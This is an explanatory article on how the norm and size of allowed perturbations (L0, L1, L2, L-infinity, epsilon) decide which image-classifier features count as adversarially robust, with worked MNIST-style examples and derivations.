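# How the size and shape of the allowed perturbations decide which features count as robust

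## Features, perturbation sets and the usual values of epsilon

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "7". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues noticed that very small changes to a picture, sometimes too small for a person to see, can often make a neural network change its answer. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. One explanation for them, from 2019, is that classifiers rely partly on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can remove or reverse. In this explanation, a feature is robust if it still predicts the label after the worst change that an adversary is allowed to make to the input. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on which changes are allowed.

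MNIST, which *BadNets* (2017) describes as a "toy" benchmark, contains greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 pixels by 28. Suppose that an image of a 4 has ink in 100 of its 784 pixels, where 0 is blank background and 1 is full ink. One change to this image raises every background pixel from 0 to 0.2, which makes the background greyer. A separate change to the original moves a few strokes by blanking ten inked pixels and filling ten blank ones with ink, so that the open top of the 4 starts to close. A robust classifier should surely ignore the first change. The second is harder to judge, because a 4 with a closed top looks like a 9, and at some point "4" stops being the right answer.

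### Measuring a change

Write $x$ for the original image as a list of numbers, $\delta$ for the list of changes, and $x+\delta$ for the result. The perturbation set $\Delta(x)$ contains all the changes that the adversary may make to $x$. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) gives an informal reading of the idea: the set covers whatever one considers equivalent to $x$. Nobody knows how to write that down for real images, so most researchers use a stand-in and allow every change up to a certain size. They measure the size with a norm,

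$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where different values of $p$ give different notions of size. Here are the four common ones, with the sizes that the two changes to the 4 have under each.

| Norm | What it measures | Greyer background | Moved strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed pixels | 684 | 20 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 136.8 | 20 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 5.2 | 4.5 |
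| L∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.2 | 1 |

(L0 is a count and does not strictly come out of the formula. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.)

The threshold $\varepsilon$, epsilon, is the largest size that the adversary may use. Together a norm and a threshold give the set

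$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

and the images $x+\delta$ that it allows form the Lp ball around $x$. In practice there is a further condition, that the changed pixels stay between 0 and 1. The choice of $p$ fixes the shape of the ball and $\varepsilon$ fixes its size, and a value of $\varepsilon$ means nothing until one knows the norm. An L∞ limit of 0.3 lets in the greyer background and keeps out the moved strokes. An L0 limit of 25 does the opposite.

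Thresholds for L∞ usually appear as fractions of 255. Image files commonly store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 of the range is the smallest step the file can record, and 8/255 means eight of those steps. Some researchers leave the pixels as whole numbers. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write $\varepsilon = 16$, which others would write as 16/255. Decimals are also common. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists its thresholds both ways, from 2/255 (0.0078) to 32/255 (0.1255). Under an L∞ limit of 8/255 (0.0314), a pixel stored as 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other pixel can change by as much at the same time.

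### Robust features

Most of the later literature builds on the definitions that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They work with two classes, so the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers; one of their examples captures how "furry" an image is. They shift and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten could make it look better.

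A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary, unperturbed data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive whenever the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so the average is high when the two agree often and strongly. (If the average is negative, $-f$ is useful instead.)

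A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the adversary:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

For each image separately, the adversary searches $\Delta(x)$ for the change that pushes $f$ furthest against the label, down for images labelled $+1$ and up for images labelled $-1$. We then multiply each resulting feature value by its label and average over the dataset. If the average is still positive, the feature is robust. If it has dropped below zero, the feature is useful but non-robust, and a classifier that relies on it will be using evidence for the wrong class when attacked.

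The second formula requires a choice of $\Delta$, and the same feature, with the same images and labels, can be robust for one choice and non-robust for another. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.5. If the worst changes in one perturbation set lower $y\cdot f$ by 0.2 on average, 0.3 remains and the feature is robust. If the worst changes in another set lower it by 0.7, the result is $-0.2$ and the feature is non-robust. The classification becomes trivial at the extremes. Every useful feature is robust if the set contains only the zero change, and none is if the adversary can replace the image with any other. This is because a feature with mean zero and variance one takes both positive and negative values, so the adversary can always choose an image that gives it the wrong sign.

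The claim that a feature is robust is therefore incomplete until somebody states $\Delta$. Ilyas and colleagues define robust features "for some specified set of valid perturbations", and they describe the notion of similarity behind this definition as "human-selected".

They also showed that real data contain useful features that are non-robust relative to the kind of small ball researchers normally use. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. For each training image they picked a class at random, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, almost all the new labels look wrong. A fresh network trained on these images nevertheless classified 63.3% of the untouched test images correctly, against 95.3% for a network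 trained on the original data. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a little of this accuracy could come from robust features, since the adversarial changes alter those slightly too. But in a second version, they relabelled all the images in each class as one fixed wrong class, so that the robust features were consistently associated with the wrong label, and the network still reached 43.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

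### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Features are hard to pull out of a large network one at a time, so most experiments score whole classifiers. The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier $C$ gets right under every permitted change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta(x_i)\,\big].$$

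An image counts as a failure if even one allowed change succeeds. The formula uses the original image's label $y_i$ for every altered version.

Computing this exactly is usually infeasible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard for Lp balls even with a single-layer network. Researchers instead run an attack, a search for a harmful $\delta$, and count the images on which it fails. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might have succeeded on some of those images. Verifiers give a lower bound, often a very loose one, by proving for particular images that no permitted change works.

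The main method for raising robust accuracy is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for network parameters $\theta$ that make the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversary inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

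For each training image, adversarial training finds the permitted change that most raises the current network's loss, then updates the network on the changed image with the original label. The search has to be repeated each time the image is used because the network has changed since the last time. Mądry and colleagues search by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back into the ball if it has left. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of 2/255 inside a ball of radius 8/255. This training discourages the network from using features that the adversary can flip within $\Delta$, so which features it discourages depends on the choice of $\Delta$.

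Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack. Results at the same threshold have improved a good deal since 2017. The ten RobustBench leaderboard models in *Auto-ART* (2026) had robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%.

### Where the usual thresholds came from

The earliest argument for a particular threshold is based on the precision of image files rather than on human eyesight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences that the file could not have recorded. This justifies only tiny values of $\varepsilon$, but the same paper used a much larger L∞ threshold of 0.25 on MNIST. They explained in a footnote that each MNIST pixel roughly encodes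 "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate a shift of 0.25 either way, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. *QShield* (2026) also cites the near-binary pixels of MNIST to justify larger thresholds there than on CIFAR-10.

The usual values of epsilon for photographs were originally chosen by looking at the images. Kurakin and colleagues attacked a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with L∞ thresholds from 2/255 to 128/255. At the top of that range, their simplest attack made the images unrecognisable to people as well. They limited all further experiments to 16/255 and below, reasoning that such changes look like "a small noise (if perceived at all)" and that the attacks already caused plenty of errors there. Only the first reason bears on what a classifier should ignore, and it is a judgement by eye, with no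 measurement of how people labelled the images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) later found about the same limit in greyscale images of ballot marks, reporting that changes were imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255.

Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They say that the perturbation set should capture perceptual similarity between images, but they give no argument for either number. They do give an upper limit: an adversary who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart. The MNIST value is more than half that limit and nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 value.

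These values became fixed mainly because researchers wanted to compare results. Croce and colleagues built their leaderboard on thresholds "established in the literature": 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses the same three values. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, to match recent work. Researchers occasionally reconsider the usual values. *SORA* (2026) keeps 8/255 for most of its datasets, "similar to all previous works", but uses 3/255 for one set of greyscale tissue images, partly out of concern that larger changes would alter what the images show.

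### The assumption that the label stays put

That concern points at the premise under the whole construction. Let $h^\star(x)$ be the true label, the one that human judges give to an image as it now looks. The premise is that

$$h^\star(x+\delta) = h^\star(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta\in\Delta(x).$$

The assumption is that no permitted change alters the true label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says this assumption motivates limiting the adversary to small changes, and Croce and colleagues say the true label "should stay the same" within the customary thresholds.

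Some definitions include the condition instead. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), a change that alters the true label does not count as an adversarial perturbation, however small it is. This is cleaner in theory, but applying it requires knowing $h^\star$ at every point the attack visits, and only people can supply those labels. In practice, robust accuracy and adversarial training reuse $y$ for the altered image instead of evaluating $h^\star$ there. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training in 2014 as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one "that copies labels from nearby points".

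Adversarial training and robust accuracy both assign a perturbed input the label of the original, which is correct only if the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. For some MNIST digits the class does change. Adversarial training then teaches the network the wrong label, and robust accuracy counts that label as correct and the true one as an error.

Most researchers who use Lp balls know that they are crude. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of adversary "highly limited" but defend it as a minimum test, because a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, though passing proves much less. The defence is reasonable for a small enough $\varepsilon$, but it assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the ball, since otherwise a change in the classifier's answer may not be a failure.

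## How the size of the set decides whether a feature is robust

Take one feature, fix the norm, and let the adversary's limit grow from zero. For each value of $\varepsilon$, the quantity to watch is the average of $y\cdot f$ after the worst permitted change:

$$R_f(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

Goh (2019) calls this the feature's robust usefulness in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, a short comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. At $\varepsilon = 0$, robust usefulness is the same as ordinary usefulness, and the feature counts as robust at every $\varepsilon$ where its robust usefulness is positive.

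A feature's robust usefulness never increases as $\varepsilon$ grows. Every change of size at most 0.1 is also a change of size at most 0.2, so an adversary with the larger limit can make every change allowed under the smaller one. For each image, the lowest value of $y\cdot f$ under the larger limit is therefore no higher than under the smaller one, and neither is the average of these values over images. So a feature that is not robust at one value of $\varepsilon$ is not robust at any larger value in the same norm.

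This argument works for any feature and for any two perturbation sets where one contains the other. It does not apply to an L∞ ball and an L2 ball that overlap without either containing the other.

The robust accuracy of a fixed classifier also falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary MNIST network that classified 99.31% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 29.45% under an L∞ limit of 0.1, 0.05% at 0.2 and 0% at 0.3. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 92.20% to 0.99% at a limit of only 2/255. If measured accuracy ever rises with $\varepsilon$, the attack must have missed harmful changes within its limit.

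### The formula for a linear feature

How fast a feature loses its usefulness is hard to work out for a deep network and easy for a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of pixel values, $a^\top x = \sum_i a_i x_i$. Goh measures each pixel from its average over the data, so that the sum has mean zero, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_a$ of the sum, so that the variance is one:

$$f(x) = \frac{a^\top x}{\sigma_a}.$$

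Because $f$ is linear, $f(x+\delta) = f(x) + f(\delta)$. The adversary has no influence on the term $f(x)$, so the whole attack comes down to making $y\cdot a^\top\delta$ as low as possible. The label makes no difference to how low this can go, because the ball contains $-\delta$ whenever it contains $\delta$. The lowest value is $-\varepsilon\|a\|_*$, where

$$\|a\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} a^\top\delta$$

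is the dual norm of $a$. Putting the pieces together gives Goh's decomposition:

$$R_f(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma_a}.$$

The dual norm is the largest rise in the weighted sum that a change of size one can produce. Suppose three pixels have weights 3, −1 and 0.5, and the adversary has an L∞ limit of 0.1. This limit applies to each pixel separately, so the adversary moves all three by the full 0.1, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum rises by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.45. The dual norm of L∞ is therefore the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, which gives a rise of 0.32 for the same limit of 0.1, and the dual of L1 is the largest absolute weight, which gives 0.3. Because the norms combine the weights differently, changing the norm can change how the same features rank in robustness.

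The worst change also has a simple form. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, note that under L∞ it is the same for every image of a class. Each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that counts against the correct label, which depends on the sign of the pixel's weight. The attack therefore shifts each whole class towards the other.

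The term Goh subtracts, which he calls the feature's non-robustness, compares how far the adversary can push the weighted sum with how much that sum varies across natural images. It does not involve the labels. If the sum hardly varies, a small push is enough to exceed that variation. Ilyas and colleagues make much the same comparison for two normally distributed classes and an L2 adversary. They trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between L2 distance and a distance defined by the data, in which a step counts for more along directions where the images vary little. For a given total variance, the extra loss under attack is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

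Goh then applied the formula to images of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features, which are weight patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. Against an L2 adversary, patterns of fine detail were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones. No pattern he plotted was clearly both useful and non-robust, so he had to build such features by combining others.

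### The critical epsilon

Goh's article stops at the decomposition. One further step, which is not in it but follows directly, gives each linear feature a number of its own. Robust usefulness falls in a straight line as $\varepsilon$ grows, and setting it to zero gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,y\,a^\top x\,]}{\|a\|_*}.$$

We call this value the critical epsilon (the name is not standard). A useful linear feature is robust at every epsilon below it and non-robust from there on. The standard deviation has cancelled, and multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the critical epsilon. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar measure for whole classifiers, which averages the size of the smallest change to each image that makes the classifier go wrong.

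Under L∞ the formula becomes very simple. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the average value of pixel $i$ lies $\mu_i$ above the midpoint in one class and $\mu_i$ below it in the other. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\sum_i a_i\mu_i}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

If every weight has the same sign as its $\mu_i$, this is a weighted average of the offsets $|\mu_i|$. So the number of pixels in a feature does not matter under L∞, and no linear feature can withstand a larger perturbation than the single pixel with the largest offset.

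Balcan and colleagues define a single-pixel feature as non-robust once $\varepsilon$ reaches $|\mu_i|$. Tsipras and colleagues describe the same cut-off as "an implicit threshold on feature correlations" that the adversary's strength imposes. They found that an adversarially trained linear classifier for the digits 5 and 7 gave no weight to pixels below such a threshold.

### Three features under an L∞ limit

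Here is a made-up example with two equally common classes of 28-by-28 greyscale images that differ in three ways:

- Strokes: 25 pixels have ink (value 1) in one class and are blank (value 0) in the other. The class means lie 0.5 either side of the midpoint.
- Background: 630 pixels average 0.7 in one class and 0.3 in the other, an offset of 0.2.
- Texture: the remaining 129 pixels carry a faint pattern and differ from mid-grey by 0.02 on average, up or down depending on the pixel and the class.

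For each of these, the feature is the average over its pixels, with the sign of each weight chosen to match the class difference. The absolute weights then add up to one, so the critical epsilon equals the offset. The table shows the offset minus $\varepsilon$, which is robust usefulness before dividing by $\sigma_a$. Dividing doesn't change the sign, so a positive entry means the feature is robust.

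| Feature | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes (±0.5) | 0.492 | 0.469 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Background (±0.2) | 0.192 | 0.169 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Texture (±0.02) | 0.012 | −0.011 | −0.28 | −0.48 |

All three features are robust at 2/255. The texture fails at 8/255, the background has failed by 0.3, and none of the three is robust at 0.5. The images and labels are the same in every column. A researcher would classify the background as robust at the usual CIFAR-10 threshold of 8/255 and as non-robust at the usual MNIST threshold of 0.3.

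The features that fail first are not necessarily the least useful, because usefulness depends on how much a feature varies within each class and the critical epsilon does not. Suppose that within each class the texture average has a standard deviation of 0.002 and the background average has a standard deviation of 0.2. The texture then has a usefulness of 0.995 and the background only 0.71. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy would rely more on the texture, even though the background's critical epsilon is ten times as large.

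The formula does not account for the limits on pixel values, which must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a stroke pixel has ink (value 1) in 75% of the images in one class and 25% in the other, and is otherwise blank (value 0). Its class means are 0.75 and 0.25, so the formula gives a critical epsilon of 0.25. However, when an image from the inkier class is blank at that pixel, the adversary cannot lower the value any further. With the limits in place, the robust usefulness is proportional to $0.25 - 0.75\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at one third instead of one quarter. The limits only remove options from the adversary, so the true critical epsilon is always at least as large as the formula's.

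### The uniform-grey limit

At an L∞ limit of 0.5, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey square. Any classifier, whether it uses linear features or a deep network, has to give that square a single label, which is correct for only one class. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed chance, which is 10% with ten equally common classes and 50% with two.

The same reasoning shows that no feature is robust at 0.5. Let $c$ be a feature's value on the grey square. The adversary can always bring $y\cdot f$ down to $y\cdot c$ or lower, and $y\cdot c$ averages to zero when the two classes are equally common.

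Real classifiers can do even worse than chance with perturbations this large, because the adversary doesn't have to turn images grey if another change does more damage. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 and raised $\varepsilon$ from 8/255 to 128/255, which is just above 0.5. Robust accuracy at 128/255 was 0%.

### Many weak features that fail together

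The texture in the example above was one weak pattern. A real image could contain thousands of patterns that are each nearly useless alone, and Tsipras and colleagues built a model to study what happens when a classifier pools them. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An input is a list of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}
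\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

$x_1$ is a single strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time if $p = 0.95$. Each of the other $d$ numbers comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the label.

For example, if $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label about 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. On clean data, this average is comfortably more accurate than the strong feature.

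An adversary allowed an L∞ change of 0.06, which is $2\eta$, can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak number. This is much smaller than each number's natural spread, but it moves every mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The same change cannot flip the sign of $x_1$, which is always 1 or −1.

Even in this small model, which feature a classifier should prefer depends on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average still classifies 97.7% of attacked inputs correctly, more than the 95% that $x_1$ achieves. The two are equally accurate near $\varepsilon = 0.0136$, and at 0.03, the critical epsilon of the average, its sign is right only half the time. If $d$ rises to a million and $\eta$ shrinks to match, the average is just as accurate on clean data, but a change of 0.006 now reverses its correlation with the label. High accuracy on clean data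 is therefore no evidence that a feature will stay predictive under a perturbation set of any particular size.

One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine $x_1$ with the weak features and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that it cannot once $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is an error rate and not a change to the image) has a robust accuracy of at most

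$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

The reason is that some attacked inputs look exactly like some clean ones. Consider inputs where $x_1$ is $+1$ and the weak numbers lean towards $-1$. On clean data these belong to class $-1$, and $x_1$ is wrong. But the adversary can produce inputs with the same distribution from class $+1$ by leaving a correct $x_1$ alone and reversing the weak numbers, and a classifier cannot distinguish the two. Across both classes, clean inputs with a wrong $x_1$ make up 5% of the data. To be 99% accurate overall, the classifier can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it must follow the weak numbers on at least four fifths of them. It will then follow the weak numbers just as often on the attacked inputs that had a correct $x_1$, where doing so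 gives the wrong answer. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, and the classifier is right on at most a fifth of them, which comes to 19% of all attacked inputs.

More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies in the data distribution. But the theorem depends on two demanding assumptions, that the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time and that there is no other robust information. Tsipras and colleagues accept that an accurate and robust classifier may exist if real images contain enough robust information to identify every object. They argue only that, on such data, existing networks may still get some of their accuracy from brittle features and lose that accuracy when they can no longer use those features.

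### Objections to the definition

So far a feature has counted as non-robust when its robust usefulness falls to zero or below. This can happen even when the predictive pattern in the feature is not fragile. Goh shows this by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one.

For example, let $g$ have a usefulness of 0.8, and suppose an attack at some L∞ threshold reduces it by only 0.1. Let $h$ be unrelated to the label, and so have zero usefulness, and suppose the same attack can shift it by 1.5. If $g$ and $h$ are uncorrelated and use different pixels, the mixture $(g+h)/\sqrt{2}$ has variance one, and the L∞ adversary can attack both parts at full strength. The mixture's usefulness is $0.8/\sqrt{2} = 0.57$, and the attack removes $1.6/\sqrt{2} = 1.13$, leaving −0.57. By the definition, the mixture is useful and non-robust, even though everything predictive in it comes from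 $g$, which the attack barely weakens. The mixture's critical epsilon is one sixteenth of that of $g$.

Goh regards this as a flaw in the definition, since a feature can qualify as non-robust through what he calls "cross contamination". He contrasts it with a construction that pools many fragile patterns, each weakly correlated with the label, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. In that construction the attack does reverse the predictive part, but the definition puts both constructions in the same category.

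Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point about their definition but replied that their experiments rule out the mixture as an explanation of their results. They pointed to the experiment with a fixed wrong label for each class, in which the new network did far better than guessing on the original test images. If non-robust features were merely mixtures, the small adversarial changes would have altered the useless part $h$ and left $g$ alone, so the network would have learned to associate $g$ with the wrong class and done badly on those images.

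This is a good answer to the factual question of whether fragile patterns in real images carry information about the label, but it does not fix the definition. A low critical epsilon alone does not show whether the attack reverses a feature's useful signal or just hides it in noise. Both sides said in 2019 that a better definition had yet to be found.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) had already given a definition that avoids this problem by leaving out the labels. It calls a function robust if, for all but a small share of inputs, no change within $\varepsilon$ moves the function's value by a fixed tolerance or more. The function must also vary across the dataset, since a constant would otherwise pass. For a linear feature, this amounts to looking only at the term that Goh subtracts. The mixture of $g$ and $h$ fails because its value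 changes too much, and we need not conclude anything about its predictive part. However, a feature may pass and still be useless for the task, and Garg and colleagues say they cannot guarantee in advance that their robust features contain any information about the labels.

Because this definition uses an average, it can label a feature non-robust even when the feature still classifies most perturbed inputs correctly. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, so its critical epsilon is 0.9. At $\varepsilon = 0.95$ the worst perturbation lowers the correlation to −0.05, which makes $x_1$ non-robust. But a classifier that uses only the sign of $x_1$ is still right 95% of the time, because a value of 1 drops to 0.05, which is still positive. The average is negative because the 5% of inputs that were already wrong have moved further to the wrong side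 and outweigh the small correct values of the rest.

Balcan and colleagues discuss this kind of gap in an appendix. Their main definition tests whether the adversary can close the distance between the class means. They compare it with an alternative that calls a feature non-robust if some permitted change makes its whole distribution in one class nearly the same as in the other. The alternative works with any chosen measure of distance between distributions. They describe two cases where the tests give opposite results.

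In one case the class means are $2.1\varepsilon$ apart. The adversary can move each class by $\varepsilon$, which leaves a gap of $0.1\varepsilon$, so the feature passes the test on means. But if the two distributions have similar shapes, they now overlap almost completely, and the feature fails the test on distributions. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the distributions are normal with standard deviation 0.2, the best possible guess after the attack would be right about 51% of the time. This disagreement is mostly a matter of degree. The remaining robust usefulness is about 0.02, so the feature would fail either test if the required minimum were substantially above zero.

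In the other case, the two classes have equal means but distributions of different shapes. Suppose a pixel is always 0.5 in one class, and in the other is 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the rest. Both means are 0.5, so the pixel value is useless by the test on means, even with no adversary. But checking whether the pixel is close to mid-grey separates the classes, and an adversary with an L∞ limit below 0.2 cannot prevent this. The test on distributions therefore counts the pixel as robust for any limit below 0.2.

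The definition of Ilyas and colleagues works better here than the test on a single pixel's mean, because it allows any function of the image to be a feature. For example, the pixel's distance from mid-grey, $|x - 0.5|$, is a useful feature after centring and scaling, and its robust usefulness reaches zero at exactly $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which agrees with the test on distributions. The sign of $x_1$ is robust for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, while $x_1$ itself fails at 0.9. A critical epsilon therefore applies only to a particular function of the pixels, and another function of the same pixels can have a higher one.

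## How the shape of the set ranks background colour against pen strokes

In the made-up example with three features, the strokes withstood a larger L∞ change (0.5) than the background (0.2). With the same images and features, the order reverses under L2 or L1, where an adversary needs a larger change to defeat the background than to defeat the strokes.

### Critical epsilon in three norms

Each feature is an average over its $k$ pixels, so every weight is $1/k$ or $-1/k$. The numerator of the critical epsilon is then the offset $\mu$, whatever the norm. Only the dual norm in the denominator changes. It is 1 for L∞, $1/\sqrt{k}$ for L2 and $1/k$ for L1, which gives

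$$\varepsilon_{\text{crit}} = \mu \;\;(\text{L}\infty), \qquad \mu\sqrt{k}\;\;(\text{L2}), \qquad \mu k\;\;(\text{L1}).$$

| Feature | Pixels | Offset | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Background | 630 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 126 |
| Texture | 129 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 2.6 |

The strokes are the most robust feature under L∞, and the background is the most robust under L2 and L1. At an L∞ limit of 0.3, the strokes are robust and the background is not. At an L2 limit of 3 it is the other way round.

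The reason is that changing more pixels adds nothing to the L∞ size of a change. In L1 every extra pixel adds its full amount, and in L2 the size grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The background has about 25 times as many pixels as the strokes, so it gains a factor of 25 in L1 and a factor of 5 in L2. Either is more than enough to make up for an offset that is only two fifths as large. (For a general Lp norm the factor is $k^{1/p}$, and the two features change places near $p = 3.5$.)

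The best linear feature also depends on the norm. Under L∞, no linear feature has a higher critical epsilon than the strokes, which have the largest offset. Under L2, the feature with the highest critical epsilon weights every pixel in proportion to its offset. It combines strokes, background and texture, and its critical epsilon of 5.6 is higher than that of any of them alone.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) argues for concentrating the weights against both L∞ and L2 perturbations. Its guarantees for a linear classifier depend on the dual norm of the weights and on a margin, which measures how far an input is from getting a different answer. Setting many weights to zero lowers both dual norms, and the paper concludes that the guaranteed radius grows. This follows only if the margin does not shrink as much. In the example here,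 dropping the background from the best L2 feature would cut its critical epsilon from 5.6 to 2.5, because the background carries most of the difference between the classes.

### Greying a background and editing a digit

A critical epsilon is an average over a dataset, but people judge images one at a time. The norms also rank changes to a single image differently, as the two changes to the 4 showed.

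Raising 630 background pixels of a handwritten digit from 0 to 0.3 leaves it easy to read, but changing far fewer pixels can turn it into a different digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), the edits that led human judges to read a new digit changed a median of 25 pixels.

Turning the background grey has an L2 size of $0.3\sqrt{630} \approx 7.5$ and an L1 size of 189. Rewriting 25 pixels has an L2 size of at most 5 and an L1 size of at most 25, since no pixel can change by more than 1. The harmless background change is therefore larger by both measures. Under L∞ the order reverses, because the background change has size 0.3 and the rewritten pixels can have size up to 1.

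This is a problem for anyone who wants a classifier to ignore the grey background, because an L2 ball large enough to contain it also contains every possible change to up to 56 pixels. The corresponding L1 ball is worse, because its radius of 189 lets the adversary erase a digit with 100 inked pixels and draw another with 89.

L∞ handles this pair of changes better but misranks others. If a speck of dust turns one blank pixel fully white, the change has L∞ size 1, while turning the whole image uniform grey takes only 0.5. L2 ranks these two changes sensibly, since the speck has size 1 and the uniform grey has size 14 if every pixel starts at 0 or 1. None of these norms ranks all such changes as a person would, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always did so would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

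Photographs from ImageNet illustrate the problem. In one, a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, a change with an L2 size of 19. Adding random noise of the same L2 size to the original photograph leaves it looking almost exactly the same. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took an L2 change of 22.

Noise across a whole image and a change to one small object can have the same L2 size. ImageNet classifiers often take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which is about 150,000 colour values. Noise with an L2 size of 19 shifts a typical value by about 0.05, or 12/255. The same L2 size is enough to shift every colour value by 0.2 in a patch 55 pixels square, which may contain the whole object. Any L2 ball that contains all noise of size 19 therefore also contains the pineapple. To classify the pineapple correctly, a classifier must change its answer within the ball, so it cannot be robust there. Tramèr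 and colleagues expect this in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

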